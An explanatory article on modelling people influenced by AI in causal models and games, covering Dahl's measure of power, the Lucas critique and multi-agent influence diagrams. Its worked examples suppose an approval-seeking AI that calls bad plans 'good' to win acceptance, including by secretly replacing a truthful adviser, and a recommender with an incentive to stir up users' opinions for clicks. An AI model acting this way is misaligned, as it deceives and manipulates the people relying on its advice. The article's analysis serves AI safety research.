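# Modeling the person an AI influences as a decision-maker in causal models

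## Causal models, decisions and the idea of power over a person

A causal model is a mathematical description of how the parts of a system depend on one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Models* explains that such a model can be used to predict what happens when someone intervenes on the system, and what would have happened had things gone differently. Medical researchers use causal models to estimate the effects of treatments. Researchers in AI safety, which studies how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it, use them to work out what an AI system stands to gain from different actions.

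Many of these systems include a person who reads the AI's recommendations, takes its advice or approves its plans. A modeller can assign fixed probabilities to what that person does in each situation, as they would for the weather, or treat the person as someone who makes choices based on their own information and goals. The second approach uses game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Which approach the modeller chooses greatly affects any estimate of how much power the AI has over the person.

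### Dahl's definition of power

The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), defined A's power over B as the extent to which A can get B to do what B "would not otherwise do". He imagined standing on a street corner and commanding all the drivers to keep to the right. They all do, but he has no power over them, because they were going to keep to the right anyway. A policeman who orders traffic to turn at a junction where most cars go straight on does have power over the drivers. The drivers' behaviour matches the order in both cases, so whether someone has power over them depends on what they would have done without the order.

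Dahl turned this idea into a number. Let w be an act by A and x a response by B. The amount of A's power over B is then

M = P(B does x, given that A does w) − P(B does x, given that A does not do w).

Dahl's example is a student, Jones, who has about one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl politely asks him to read it, the chance stays at one in a hundred and M is 0. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred and M is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.

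M ranges from −1 to 1. It is negative, for example, when a father asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn, and the son, who would otherwise have stayed home, goes swimming. The political scientist William Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, called this a spite reaction. He noted that the father still has a kind of control, because if he expects this reaction he can ask for the opposite of what he wants.

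M is always specific to a particular act and a particular response. A professor who can make Jones read a book may have no influence over whether Jones goes swimming, so Dahl thought a bare statement that A has power over B was close to useless. M does not depend on what A intends or on whether B ends up better or worse off. A doctor whose patient takes up exercise on her advice has power over the patient in this sense, just as a swindler has power over his victim.

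Riker compared Dahl's definition with four others and found that they measure different things. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik, for instance, define power as a voter's chance of casting the vote that settles the outcome. In a group of three people who have an equal say in the outcome and no influence over one another, each has a power of one third by their definition and zero by Dahl's. Dahl's definition suits the study of advice, which is concerned with what B does.

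Dahl confined the relation to human beings, so applying it to an AI extends his idea. The extension is fairly natural, because we can measure an AI's effect on someone without settling whether the AI has intentions. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) makes a similar comparison for an AI that can only talk. It defines the adviser's power as the largest change the adviser's messages could make to what happens, relative to a baseline in which the person has no adviser. For a single choice between two actions, this is the largest absolute value of Dahl's difference that any message could produce. Such an AI can have power over people even though they are free to ignore it, just as M was 0.98 for Jones even though he was free to leave the book unread.

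### Interventions and counterfactuals

Dahl chose not to equate power with causation because he thought doing so would involve him in unsolved philosophical problems. His own research shows why they are hard to avoid. He and two colleagues ranked 34 United States senators by their influence over the Senate, using recorded votes as evidence of each senator's prior position. He then noticed a difficulty that he called the problem of the chameleon. A senator might take no position on any bill, guess how the majority will vote, and vote the same way. If he always guesses right, the Senate passes every bill he votes for and defeats every bill he votes against. A measure that subtracts the passage rate of bills he votes against from that of bills he votes for gives him 1 − 0 = 1, the highest possible score, although he influences nobody.

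Dahl treated this as a shortage of data, which a researcher could fix by watching what senators do before the vote. That is fair, but the example also shows a weakness in the formula as he wrote it. "The probability of x given w" describes how often x accompanies w, and the two can occur together even if w doesn't cause x. The definition requires the probability of x if someone *makes* w happen.

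Structural causal models supply the notation for this. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses a version in which each variable's value is a function of its parents (the variables with arrows pointing into it) and one outside factor, which stands for whatever the modeller has left out. All the randomness is in the outside factors, so once they have values, the functions determine everything else.

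To represent an intervention, the modeller replaces one variable's function with a constant and leaves the other functions alone. The usual notation is do(W = w), and it comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Setting a variable in this way cuts it off from its own causes, while its effects still follow from it. (An intervention can also swap in a different function rather than a constant, which is useful for describing a change in how an AI behaves across many situations.) The causal version of Dahl's measure is therefore

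M = P(x | do(w)) − P(x | do(not w)).

In the chameleon's case, do(vote for) cuts the arrow from the majority's leanings to the senator's vote. Suppose the Senate passes 60% of bills. Except for the rare bill decided by a single vote, it will still pass 60% whether someone forces the senator to vote for or against. The difference is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, as it should be.

"Would not otherwise do" can also be a counterfactual claim about one particular occasion, and a model of interventions is not enough to evaluate it. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard procedure for counterfactuals. The modeller updates the probabilities of the outside factors given what actually happened, then intervenes, then recomputes the result with the updated probabilities.

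Another of Dahl's examples shows what this involves. Suppose the Senate votes for a tax rise with probability 0.4 if the President makes a televised appeal and 0.1 if he does not. Suppose also that his decision to appeal is independent of the Senate's mood, so M is 0.3 on either version of the formula. If the President did appeal and the rise passed, would it have passed without the appeal?

The answer depends on how the Senate's mood produces the two probabilities. The rise might pass regardless in 10% of cases, pass only after an appeal in 30%, and fail regardless in the remaining 60%. Since it passed after an appeal, the 60% are ruled out, and the chance that the appeal made the difference is 0.3 / 0.4, or 75%. But appeals might sometimes backfire. If the rise passes only *without* an appeal in 10% of cases, passes only *with* one in 40%, and fails regardless in the other 50%, the probabilities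 of passage are again 0.4 and 0.1, and M is again 0.3, but the appeal certainly made the difference. Even a perfect experiment on the effects of presidential appeals could not distinguish these two possibilities. Answering the counterfactual question requires the functions themselves, which specify how the Senate responds to an appeal in each possible mood.

### Diagrams with decisions in them

So far every variable has come with a function. Choices are hard to describe this way because what someone chooses depends on what they are trying to achieve and what they know. Influence diagrams therefore use three kinds of node. A chance node is a variable whose probabilities given its parents are fixed by the modeller. A utility node represents an agent's payoff. A decision node represents a choice, and Everitt and colleagues describe it as having no function until an agent selects one.

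Arrows into a decision node are called information links, and they show what the agent can observe when choosing. If there is no arrow from a variable to a decision, the agent has to choose without seeing that variable.

Everitt and colleagues use the example of an algorithm that picks posts to show to a user. The choice of posts is a decision node, and the user's opinion is a chance node that depends on the posts. The user's clicks, which depend on both the posts and the opinion, are the algorithm's utility. The algorithm's choice is the only decision in the diagram. The user's opinions and clicks follow functions that the modeller has already written down.

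A model can include several agents. The computer scientists Daphne Koller and Brian Milch developed multi-agent influence diagrams, or MAIDs, in which each decision and utility belongs to a particular agent. Hammond and colleagues illustrate them with a job market. A worker is either hard-working or lazy and decides whether to go to university. A firm then decides whether to offer the worker a job. The firm can see the worker's education but not their temperament, so the diagram has an arrow from education to the firm's decision but none from temperament.

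In these diagrams, as in game theory, a *decision rule* maps what an agent observes at a decision to probabilities over the available actions. One such rule is "offer a job to everyone with a degree and to nobody else". An agent's *policy* is the set of its decision rules, one for each decision it faces. Once every agent has a policy, the modeller can calculate the probability of any outcome. If the rest of the diagram consists of structural functions, the result is an ordinary structural causal model, and interventions and counterfactuals work as before.

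The remaining step is to say which policies the agents will choose. A *best response* is a policy that maximises an agent's expected utility given the other agents' policies. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which each is a best response to the others. In the job market example, a job offer adds 5 to the worker's utility, and going to university subtracts 1 for a hard-working person and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains by hiring hard workers and loses by hiring lazy ones. If only hard workers went to university, the firm's best response would be to hire exactly those with degrees. But a lazy worker would then gain 5 − 2 = 3 by going to university, so lazy workers would go too, and a degree would no longer distinguish them from hard workers. These policies are therefore not a Nash equilibrium, because the workers' policy is not a best response to the firm's.

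An equilibrium presumes that agents work out their best responses correctly, and people often do not. A game can also have more than one equilibrium. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) describes a game in which one side decides whether to stand by a threat of retaliation while its adversary decides whether to attack. Standing by the threat and not attacking are best responses to each other, and so are bluffing and attacking.

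### The plan-approval example

A small example illustrates most of these ideas. A person has to accept or reject a plan, which is good with probability 0.3 and bad with probability 0.7. The person cannot tell whether the plan is good, but an AI can. The AI says either "good" or "bad", and the person then decides. The person gets +1 for accepting a good plan, −1 for accepting a bad one, and 0 for rejecting.

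The AI comes in two versions. The approval-seeking AI gets a payoff of 1 if the person accepts and 0 otherwise, while the shared-goal AI gets the same payoff as the person.

| Plan | Person's choice | Person's payoff | Approval-seeking AI's payoff | Shared-goal AI's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (probability 0.3) | Accept | +1 | 1 | +1 |
| Good (probability 0.3) | Reject | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad (probability 0.7) | Accept | −1 | 1 | −1 |
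| Bad (probability 0.7) | Reject | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the plan is good, everyone does better if the person accepts it. The approval-seeking AI's goal conflicts with the person's only when the plan is bad, and the plan is usually bad.

Without advice, the person can expect 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4 from accepting and 0 from rejecting, so they reject. More generally, someone who believes the plan is good with probability q expects q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 from accepting, which is positive only when q is above one half. Advice can therefore change the choice of a person who weighs the odds correctly only if it raises their confidence in the plan from 0.3 to at least 0.5, the point at which they are indifferent. Advice could be worth at most 0.3 to them, which is what they would get on average if they always knew which plans were good and accepted only those.

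The version with the approval-seeking AI is close to a well-known example in economics. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) consider a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge who wants to reach the right verdict. The probability of guilt is 0.3, and the judge acquits if she learns nothing more. Her payoff is 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so convicting rather than acquitting raises her payoff by 1 if the defendant is guilty and lowers it by 1 if not. The person faces the same gain and loss when choosing between accepting and rejecting. One important difference is that the law obliges the prosecutor to report honestly whatever his investigation finds, whereas the AI can say "good" about a plan it knows to be bad.

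Let x be accepting the plan and w be the AI saying "good". Dahl's measure then needs the probability that the person accepts after hearing "good" and the probability that they accept under the alternative to w. The table doesn't determine the first probability. A person who takes the AI at its word will accept, but one who suspects that this AI calls every plan good will learn nothing from hearing it and will reject. If the alternative to w is having no adviser, the second probability is 0, because the person on their own always rejects. But the alternative is open to dispute. It might instead be an AI that says "bad", or one that follows a different rule for deciding what to say, and the person may or may not be aware of the change. A model of the AI's power over this person therefore has to specify what the person would have chosen otherwise and what determines that choice, because the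 payoffs and probabilities in the table don't.

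## What a model leaves out when the person is a chance node

The simplest way to model a person's choice is to assign it a fixed probability in each situation. Everitt and colleagues do this for the user in their content-recommendation example, and it works well for their aim of finding out what the algorithm stands to gain. Fixed probabilities are less reliable for judging how much power an AI has over someone, because people may stop taking an adviser's advice once they learn that its behaviour has changed.

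### Incentives in a single-agent diagram

Influence diagrams began as a way to help people make decisions. Everitt and colleagues use them to predict what a machine learning system will do if it is good at pursuing its objective. Their *causal influence diagrams* contain one agent making one decision, and the arrows between the other variables represent cause and effect.

The full recommendation diagram separates the user's original opinions, which the algorithm can only estimate, from their later opinions, which the posts help shape and which affect clicks. The designers want the algorithm to show people posts that interest them, but not to change people's opinions to get more clicks.

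An *instrumental control incentive* is a formal way of describing what the designers are worried about. Let X be a variable, such as the user's later opinions, and let U be the agent's utility. Write U(X_d) for the utility the agent would get if X took the value it would have had under some other decision d, while everything else followed from the decision the agent actually made. Given what the agent observes, o, it has an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, there is some d for which

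E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o].

In a post in the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues suggest imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy would change the agent's utility, the agent has an incentive to control X.

Suppose, for example, that political posts stir users up, and get 6 clicks from a user who is stirred up but only 4 from one who is calm. Apolitical posts leave users calm and get 5 clicks. The algorithm does best by showing political posts. If it showed them but the user's opinions stayed as they would have been after apolitical posts, it would get 4 clicks instead of 6. Because of this difference, there is an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. The effect on opinions is the only reason to choose political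 posts here, since without it they would get fewer clicks than apolitical ones.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a modeller can check for such incentives without any numbers. A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path (a chain of arrows pointing the same way) runs from the decision through X to the agent's utility. The user's later opinions lie on such a path, but their original opinions do not, because the algorithm cannot affect them, even though it might get more clicks if it could choose them. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program that would benefit if its opponent resigned immediately but has no way to make that happen.

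The path criterion also suggests a remedy. The designers could reward the algorithm for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, which would remove the path from later opinions to the algorithm's utility. With the numbers above, political posts would score 4 and apolitical posts 5, so the algorithm would choose apolitical posts. This works only if the predictions leave out the effect of earlier posts on the user, so Everitt and colleagues suggest training the predictor on posts that users see individually. Carey and colleagues add that removing an incentive on one variable achieves little if another variable acts as a proxy for it.

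The criterion is limited as a way to measure power. Without a path there is no incentive, whatever functions the modeller chooses. A path makes an incentive possible, but the diagram alone does not show whether there is one or how strong it is. An incentive is also different from power. The redesigned algorithm has no incentive to change the user's opinions, but the posts it picks may still change them as a side effect, and Dahl's measure would count that change as power.

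The user in this diagram has no decision or utility node. Treating their opinions as a chance node is reasonable, since people do not usually choose their opinions the way they choose a meal. Clicking is more like a choice, and a user who discovered that the algorithm was trying to agitate them might click less or close the app.

### A record of truthful advice

The plan-approval example shows how much can depend on this. Suppose a truthful AI has been advising the person for some time. They have accepted every plan it called good and rejected every plan it called bad. A modeller who treats the person's choice as a chance node would use this record to set

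P(accept | "good") = 1 and P(accept | "bad") = 0.

If the approval-seeking AI replaces the truthful AI, its best policy in this model is to call every plan good, which gives it a payoff of 1, compared with 0.3 for telling the truth. It has an instrumental control incentive on the person's choice, because its payoff would fall from 1 to 0 if the person chose as they would have after hearing "bad". Dahl's measure, comparing the two messages, is M = 1 − 0 = 1, the highest possible value. The person accepts every plan and loses an average of 0.4 per plan.

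A person who knows that the AI calls every plan good would not go along with this. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a plan is good once the AI has called it good is

(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.3,

which is what it was before the AI spoke. Accepting is still worth −0.4 and rejecting is still worth 0, so the person rejects every plan. The AI gets nothing, and its power relative to having no adviser is 0.

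Modeling the person as a chance node still gives the right answer for some changes in the AI's behaviour. Suppose the AI calls every good plan "good", along with one in seven of the bad ones. It then says "good" about 40% of plans, and three quarters of those are good. A person who knows this should still accept them, as the chance node implies.

| What the AI does | Acceptance with the chance node | Person's average payoff | Acceptance if the person knows the AI's rule | Person's average payoff |
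|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth | 30% | 0.3 | 30% | 0.3 |
| Also calls one in seven bad plans good | 40% | 0.2 | 40% | 0.2 |
| Calls every plan good | 100% | −0.4 | 0% | 0 |

The chance node also gives the right answer for the shared-goal AI. That AI does best by telling the truth, so the person keeps getting the kind of advice that produced the data. But in the model, the approval-seeking AI can exploit the person's trust without losing any of it, so its best policy is to lie as much as possible. This creates conditions very different from those in which the modeller collected the data.

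Even the AI's incentives depend on which responses the modeller has fixed. If the responses were recorded from someone who rejected every plan, the AI's message would not affect its payoff, so it would have no incentive to influence the person's choice. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, gives a similar example, in which an agent sets the two dials of a combination lock that opens at 9-9. The agent has an incentive to control the second dial if the first is at 9, but not if the first is stuck at 8, because then no setting of the second dial opens the lock.

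### The Lucas critique

Economists had the same problem in the early 1970s, when they used equations estimated from past data on spending, investment and prices to predict what would happen if governments adopted different policies. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that this was unsound. The equations summarise the decisions of consumers and firms, which depend on what people expect the government to do. If the policy changes and people know it, they will decide differently, and the old equations will no longer hold.

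One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy new equipment. The economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of such policies by assuming that firms expect any change to be permanent. But governments often use a credit as a temporary stimulus, and a firm that expects it to end soon has a strong reason to buy now. In Lucas's simple model, if the credit is typically off for five years and then on for one, switching it on raises the amount of equipment firms want by about 4.5 times as much as it would if firms expected the credit to be permanent. If the credit is frequent but always short-lived, it raises that amount by about 7 times as much.

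In the plan-approval example, the AI's rule for choosing messages corresponds to government policy, and the probabilities in the chance node correspond to the old equations. A modeller who assumes fixed responses will underestimate the effect of the tax credit but overestimate the power of the dishonest AI, so raising or lowering every estimate cannot correct the problem.

Lucas thought the equations were often good at predicting the next few quarters, and that his objection seldom mattered for that purpose. He also thought that if a government changes its policy without announcing it, people will find out gradually and their responses will be hard to predict. He accepted that governments can sometimes fool people, but saw no reason to expect the old equations to be accurate when that happens. He wrote that policymakers who want to predict how citizens will respond "must take the latter into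 their confidence".

Economists disagree about how much the critique matters in practice. Marcellino and Salmon observe that some accept it almost without question while many others ignore it. Its logic is hard to fault, but it doesn't establish how far or how quickly people will respond to a particular change. In the plan-approval example, the response is drastic because the AI goes from perfect honesty to sending a message that carries no information.

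### Whether power requires a decision node

A model can represent Dahl's kind of power without giving the person a decision node. Dahl's formula needs the probability of B's response when A acts and the probability when A does not, and a chance node can supply both. Dahl could calculate his power over Jones, the student who might read a book over the holidays, without knowing why Jones responds to threats.

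A modeller can repair the chance node in the plan-approval example by letting the person's response depend on the AI's rule as well as its message. The probability of accepting after "good" would then be 1 if the AI is truthful and 0 if it calls every plan good. The formula then gives the correct answer for a person who knows the rule. Lucas proposed something similar for economics, with equations whose coefficients vary with the government's policy.

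It is hard to find the probabilities of the person's responses under each rule the AI might follow. The AI could call any fraction of bad plans good, so there are infinitely many possible rules, and the record covers only one. The modeller needs a theory of how the person would respond to the others. A decision node provides one, because the modeller can work out the person's response from their payoffs and what they know. The theory may be wrong, but it gives an answer for rules nobody has tried.

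A modeller who treats the person as a chance node cannot distinguish people who behave alike for different reasons. Suppose Anna and Ben have identical records of following a truthful AI, so the same chance node describes both of them until the AI changes. Anna accepts the plans the AI calls good because she has reason to think they are good, while Ben accepts them out of habit. If both are told that the AI now calls every plan good, Anna will start rejecting plans, and the AI's power over her will fall to 0. Ben may carry on as before, in which case the AI's power over him stays at 1.

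The record can also omit options the person has but does not use. Suppose the person can inspect a plan to learn for certain whether it is good, but doing so lowers their payoff by 0.1. While the AI is truthful, following its advice is worth 0.3 on average and inspecting every plan is worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so they never inspect. A chance node based on this record would give inspection a probability of zero. If the person learns that the AI calls every plan good, inspection becomes their best option, because it is still worth 0.2 and rejecting every plan is worth 0. They would then inspect each plan and accept the good ones, regardless of the AI's messages.

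A model can include the person's interests without giving the person a decision. Carey does this in his model of the shutdown problem, in which an AI acts, a person may ask it to shut down, and the AI obeys or doesn't. The person's utility appears in the diagram, but their request is a chance node. A modeller can likewise calculate that someone who accepts every plan loses 0.4 each time. But if the person's response is a chance node, the loss doesn't affect what they do, so they go on accepting bad plans indefinitely, even though they could avoid the loss by saying no.

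### When a chance node is enough

A chance node still has an advantage when the aim is to show that an AI is safe. Carey points out that his model of shutdown allows the person to behave in any way, while an earlier model covered only people who are rational or approximately so. A proof that holds for every possible pattern of requests also holds for people who are tired, confused or careless. With a decision node, the modeller must make assumptions about how people choose, and real people may not fit them.

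A chance node is also adequate for a single act of influence that the person does not expect. Suppose the approval-seeking AI secretly replaces the truthful one. When the replacement calls the next plan good, the person has the same information and beliefs as before, so they accept, and the AI's power over that one choice really is 1.

This may not last. If the person finds out how each accepted plan turned out, they have a 70% chance of discovering a bad plan after the first and a 97% chance of discovering at least one after three (1 − 0.3³ = 0.973). The truthful AI never led them to accept a bad plan, so they can tell from a single failure that something has changed. If they never find out, the deception could go on much longer, and the chance node would remain accurate until it ended.

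Researchers can also measure how people respond under the conditions they care about. They might tell people that an AI calls every plan good, record how often they accept, and use those frequencies as the probabilities in a chance node. This would work even if people respond irrationally, provided their behaviour is stable and the AI keeps following the same rule.

Everitt, Fox and colleagues allow the single-agent criterion to be used when other agents are present, as long as nothing else in the system adapts to the change under study. They note that this condition often fails. For example, an adversary who knows that an agent has gained more information may act more cautiously, which can leave the agent worse off.

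Adaptation can also create incentives where a single-agent diagram has no path. Carey warns that if another player observes an agent's policy and responds strategically, the two policies can affect each other in ways the diagram does not show. Suppose a person decides whether to give an AI a task, and the AI then does the work carefully or cuts corners. Because the work comes after the person's decision, no arrow can run from its quality to that decision. By the path criterion, the AI has no incentive to influence the person's choice through the way it works. But if the person knows how the AI usually works, an AI that benefits from getting the task has a reason to adopt a policy of working carefully. The AI's decision rule affects the person's choice, but the diagram has no variable for that rule.

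## Giving the person a decision node in a causal game

Once the person has a decision node and a utility node, the plan-approval example becomes a diagram with two decision-makers.

### The plan-approval example as a diagram

*Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) defines a multi-agent influence diagram as a set of agents and a set of chance, decision and utility variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. Each utility variable is a fixed function of its parents and has no outgoing arrows. An agent's payoff is the sum of its utility variables.

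The plan-approval example has five variables:

| Variable | Kind | Owner | Arrows come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan (good or bad) | Chance | None | Nothing |
| Message | Decision | AI | Plan |
| Choice | Decision | Person | Message |
| Person's payoff | Utility | Person | Plan, choice |
| AI's payoff | Utility | AI | Choice (and plan, for the shared-goal AI) |

There is no arrow from the plan to the choice, because the person cannot tell whether the plan is good. There is also no arrow from the message to either payoff, so what the AI says affects the payoffs only if it changes what the person does.

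A decision rule has the same form as the probabilities of a chance node, so once an agent has a rule, the modeller can treat its decision as a chance node. When both agents have rules, the diagram becomes a *Bayesian network*, an ordinary probability model in which every variable has fixed probabilities given its parents. The probability of any combination of plan, message and choice is

P(plan) × P(message | plan) × P(choice | message),

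where the second term is the AI's rule and the third is the person's.

Suppose the AI says "good" about every good plan and half of the bad ones, and the person accepts every plan it calls good. The probability that the plan is good and the person accepts it is 0.3 × 1 × 1 = 0.3, and the probability that it is bad and they accept it is 0.7 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.35. The AI's average payoff is 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.65, and the person's is 0.3 − 0.35 = −0.05.

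A model with the person as a chance node would give the same figures. But in the game the person chooses their rule, and they would do better to reject every plan and get 0. Their rule is not a best response, so these two policies are not an equilibrium.

### Whose rule matters for whose choice

Koller and Milch wanted to know when an agent needs to consider another agent's decision rule to choose well. They say that one decision *strategically relies* on another if changing only the rule at the second can make a previously optimal rule at the first suboptimal. The person's choice relies on the AI's message in this sense, because accepting the plans the AI calls good is optimal if the AI is truthful, but not if it calls every plan good.

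The person hears the message before choosing, but still needs to know the rule used to choose it. A chess player does not need to know how their opponent settled on the last move, because they can see the board. Koller and Milch explain the difference with a simple card game. One player looks at a card and decides whether to bet. A second player, who sees the bet but not the card, then decides whether to bet too, and needs to know the first player's rule to work out what the bet reveals about the card. In the plan-approval example, the plan is the card and the message is the bet.

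A modeller can test for strategic reliance using only the graph's arrows. To check whether decision D relies on decision D′, the modeller gives D′ a new parent that represents the decision rule at D′. D relies on D′ if information can pass from this new parent to one of the payoffs of D's owner that D can affect, given D itself and everything its owner observes when making it.

Information passes along a chain of arrows, or between two effects of a common cause, unless the middle variable is already known. It passes between two causes of a common effect only if that effect, or something it leads to, is known. For example, the AI's rule and the quality of the plan are unrelated until the person hears the message. Once they hear "good", the two are connected, because the more readily the AI says "good", the less likely this plan is to be good.

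The path for the person's choice is therefore

AI's rule → message ← plan → person's payoff.

The person knows the message, which opens the path, and does not know the plan, which would block it. So their choice relies on the AI's rule. For the AI's decision, the path is

person's rule → choice → AI's payoff.

The AI does not know the choice when it sends its message, so this path is also open, and each decision relies on the other.

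The result changes if the person can see the plan. Seeing it blocks the first path, so the person can accept good plans and reject bad ones without thinking about the AI's rule. The path also disappears if the AI cannot see the plan, because its message then can't reveal anything about the plan. The person has to consider the AI's rule only because the AI knows something that affects the person's payoff and that the person doesn't know.

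If the test finds no open path, there is no strategic reliance, whatever the probabilities and payoffs. An open path shows only that reliance is possible. For example, if the person got +1 for accepting any plan, good or bad, they would accept every plan whatever the AI's rule, even though the arrows would be the same.

### Solving a game in parts

These relationships determine the order in which a modeller can solve a game. In Koller and Milch's example, Alice wants to build a patio, but her neighbour Bob's tree would block its view of the sea. She first decides whether to poison the tree. Bob, who can see whether the tree is sick but not whether Alice poisoned it, then decides whether to call a tree doctor. Finally, Alice decides whether to build the patio, knowing whether the doctor came but not whether the tree is healthy.

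Bob's decision does not rely on either of Alice's. He can see the state of the tree, and how it got that way does not affect its chances of survival. A modeller can therefore work out Bob's best rule first, then Alice's rule for the patio, and finally whether she should poison the tree. If some decisions rely on one another, the modeller has to solve those together, but can still separate them from the rest of the game.

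In the plan-approval example, the AI's and the person's decisions have to be solved together. If the person were more likely to accept after one message than after the other, the approval-seeking AI would always send that message, whatever the plan. The message would then carry no information, so the person would still think the plan has a 30% chance of being good and would reject it. This contradicts the assumption that they accept more often after that message.

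In an equilibrium, then, the person must accept the plan equally often after either message. Their confidence in the plan must average 0.3 across the messages they hear, so at least one message that the AI sends leaves it at 0.3 or lower. They always reject the plan after that message, so they must always reject it after the other one too.

So the person rejects every plan in every Nash equilibrium, and the AI's power relative to having no adviser is 0. In the chance-node model, which was based on a record of truthful advice, the AI's power was 1. The new result follows from the payoffs and what each side can observe, so the modeller did not have to assume that the AI would call every plan good. With the shared-goal AI, honest advice that the person follows is an equilibrium, but not the only one.

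### From diagrams to causal games

Koller and Milch designed their diagrams for finding equilibria, and the arrows between chance variables need only describe how those variables are correlated. Working out the effects of interventions requires arrows that represent cause and effect. A causal Bayesian network correctly predicts these effects, and Hammond and colleagues define a *causal game* as a multi-agent influence diagram that becomes such a network whatever policies the agents choose.

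Suppose a truthful AI advises a person who follows its advice. When the AI says "good", the person gets a payoff of 1. An ordinary multi-agent influence diagram is enough to make this prediction. Now suppose someone secretly tampers with the system so that the message always reads "good". The person accepts every plan and gets −0.4 on average. To predict this, the modeller has to know that the plan affects the message and not the other way round, so that changing the message leaves the plan as it was. (The person's rule stays the same here because they don't know about the tampering. For changes that people do know about, Hammond and colleagues add *mechanism variables*, which stand for the agents' rules and the game's probabilities.)

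A *structural causal game* also supports counterfactuals, because it becomes a structural causal model once every agent has chosen a policy.

This requires the modeller to say where the randomness in a person's choices comes from. Suppose someone accepts 80% of the plans the AI calls good and 20% of those it calls bad, so Dahl's measure for the two messages is M = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the AI says "good" and they accept, whether they would have accepted had it said "bad" depends on the source of that randomness.

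Hammond and colleagues point out that infinitely many functions can produce the same decision rule, and they propose a default in which the agent randomises separately in each situation. What the person did after "good" is then independent of what they would have done after "bad". The chance that they would have accepted after "bad" is still 20%, so there is an 80% chance that the message made the difference.

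But people also have trusting days and suspicious days. Suppose that whenever this person is in the mood to accept a plan the AI calls bad, they would also accept one it calls good. They would accept after "good" on 80% of days, and those days include the 20% on which they would also accept after "bad". If they accept after "good", the chance that they would have accepted after "bad" too is then 0.2 / 0.8 = 25%, and the chance that the message made the difference is 75%. Hammond and colleagues offer their default for when the modeller has no better information, and there is no particular reason to expect people to behave as it assumes.

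A causal game is enough to calculate Dahl's measure. The structural version is needed to determine whether the AI's advice was responsible for one particular decision, as in a dispute over who is to blame for a bad plan. Hammond and colleagues recommend the simpler model for questions that don't involve counterfactuals, because it requires less knowledge of how the variables are related.

### Deterrence with a strategic adversary

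Vonk and colleagues illustrate the move from a chance node to a decision node with an example from international security. A country gives its adversary either an explicit or a vague warning against attacking. The country is equally likely to be strong or weak, and its strength affects both the warning it gives and whether the adversary attacks.

In the first influence diagram, the warning is the country's decision and the attack is a chance node. In the second, the attack is the adversary's decision. The adversary loses 1,000 by attacking a strong country and gains 1 by attacking a weak one. The country gets 1 if it is not attacked, 0 if it is attacked while strong and −1 if it is attacked while weak.

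Vonk and colleagues examine an equilibrium in which the country gives an explicit warning when it is strong and a vague one when it is weak. The adversary attacks only if the country is weak, whatever the warning. When the country gives an explicit warning, its expected payoff is therefore 1. If its allies force it to give an explicit warning regardless of its strength, its expected payoff is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.

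In this equilibrium, peace always follows an explicit warning and an attack always follows a vague one. But the chance of an attack is one half whichever warning the country is forced to give, so the warning has no power over the adversary by the causal version of Dahl's measure. Someone who looked only at the record would wrongly conclude that explicit warnings work perfectly.

A chance node with the same probabilities of attack would also give payoffs of 1 and 0. The decision node becomes useful when the adversary's situation changes. Suppose the adversary builds a defence against retaliation, so that it gains 1 by attacking any country and gets 0 by holding back. With a decision node, the model predicts that the adversary will start attacking strong countries too. Someone would have to change a chance node's probabilities to get the same prediction.

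### Alternatives to causal games

Modellers traditionally draw a game of this kind as a tree, with a branch for each thing that could happen at each step. The plan-approval example has two kinds of plan, two messages and two choices, so its tree has eight endings. They group the points in the tree that the person cannot tell apart, such as hearing "good" about a good plan and hearing "good" about a bad one.

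Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, prove several equivalences between trees and multi-agent influence diagrams, but only the diagrams show which variables affect which. The approval-seeking AI and the shared-goal AI have trees of the same shape with different payoffs at the ends. In their diagrams, only the shared-goal AI's payoff has an arrow from the plan. Trees also grow exponentially with the number of decisions. But they can be much more compact than diagrams when the available decisions depend on what has already happened, for instance if rejecting a plan ends the matter and accepting it leads to a long series of further choices.

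*Settable systems* are another way to combine causal models with strategic behaviour. As Hammond and colleagues describe them, they include two versions of each variable that someone could intervene on, one for the value it is set to and one for how it responds to the rest of the system. The modeller must also specify how each agent chooses an action and how the agents settle on one equilibrium. This could suit a modeller who knows how people learn to trust or distrust an adviser. A causal game requires only an assumption about which rules count as rational, so it may give several answers.

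Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, leave out payoffs. They start with a structural causal model, assign some of its variables to agents, and build a tree in which each agent can set its own variable to any value when its turn comes. They call the result a *causal concurrent game structure*. In their example, a car with a distracted driver approaches an obstacle, a detection system signals to a driving assistant, and the assistant brakes. If the detection system had not signalled, the assistant would not have braked and the car would have crashed, so the signal was a cause of the car avoiding a crash.

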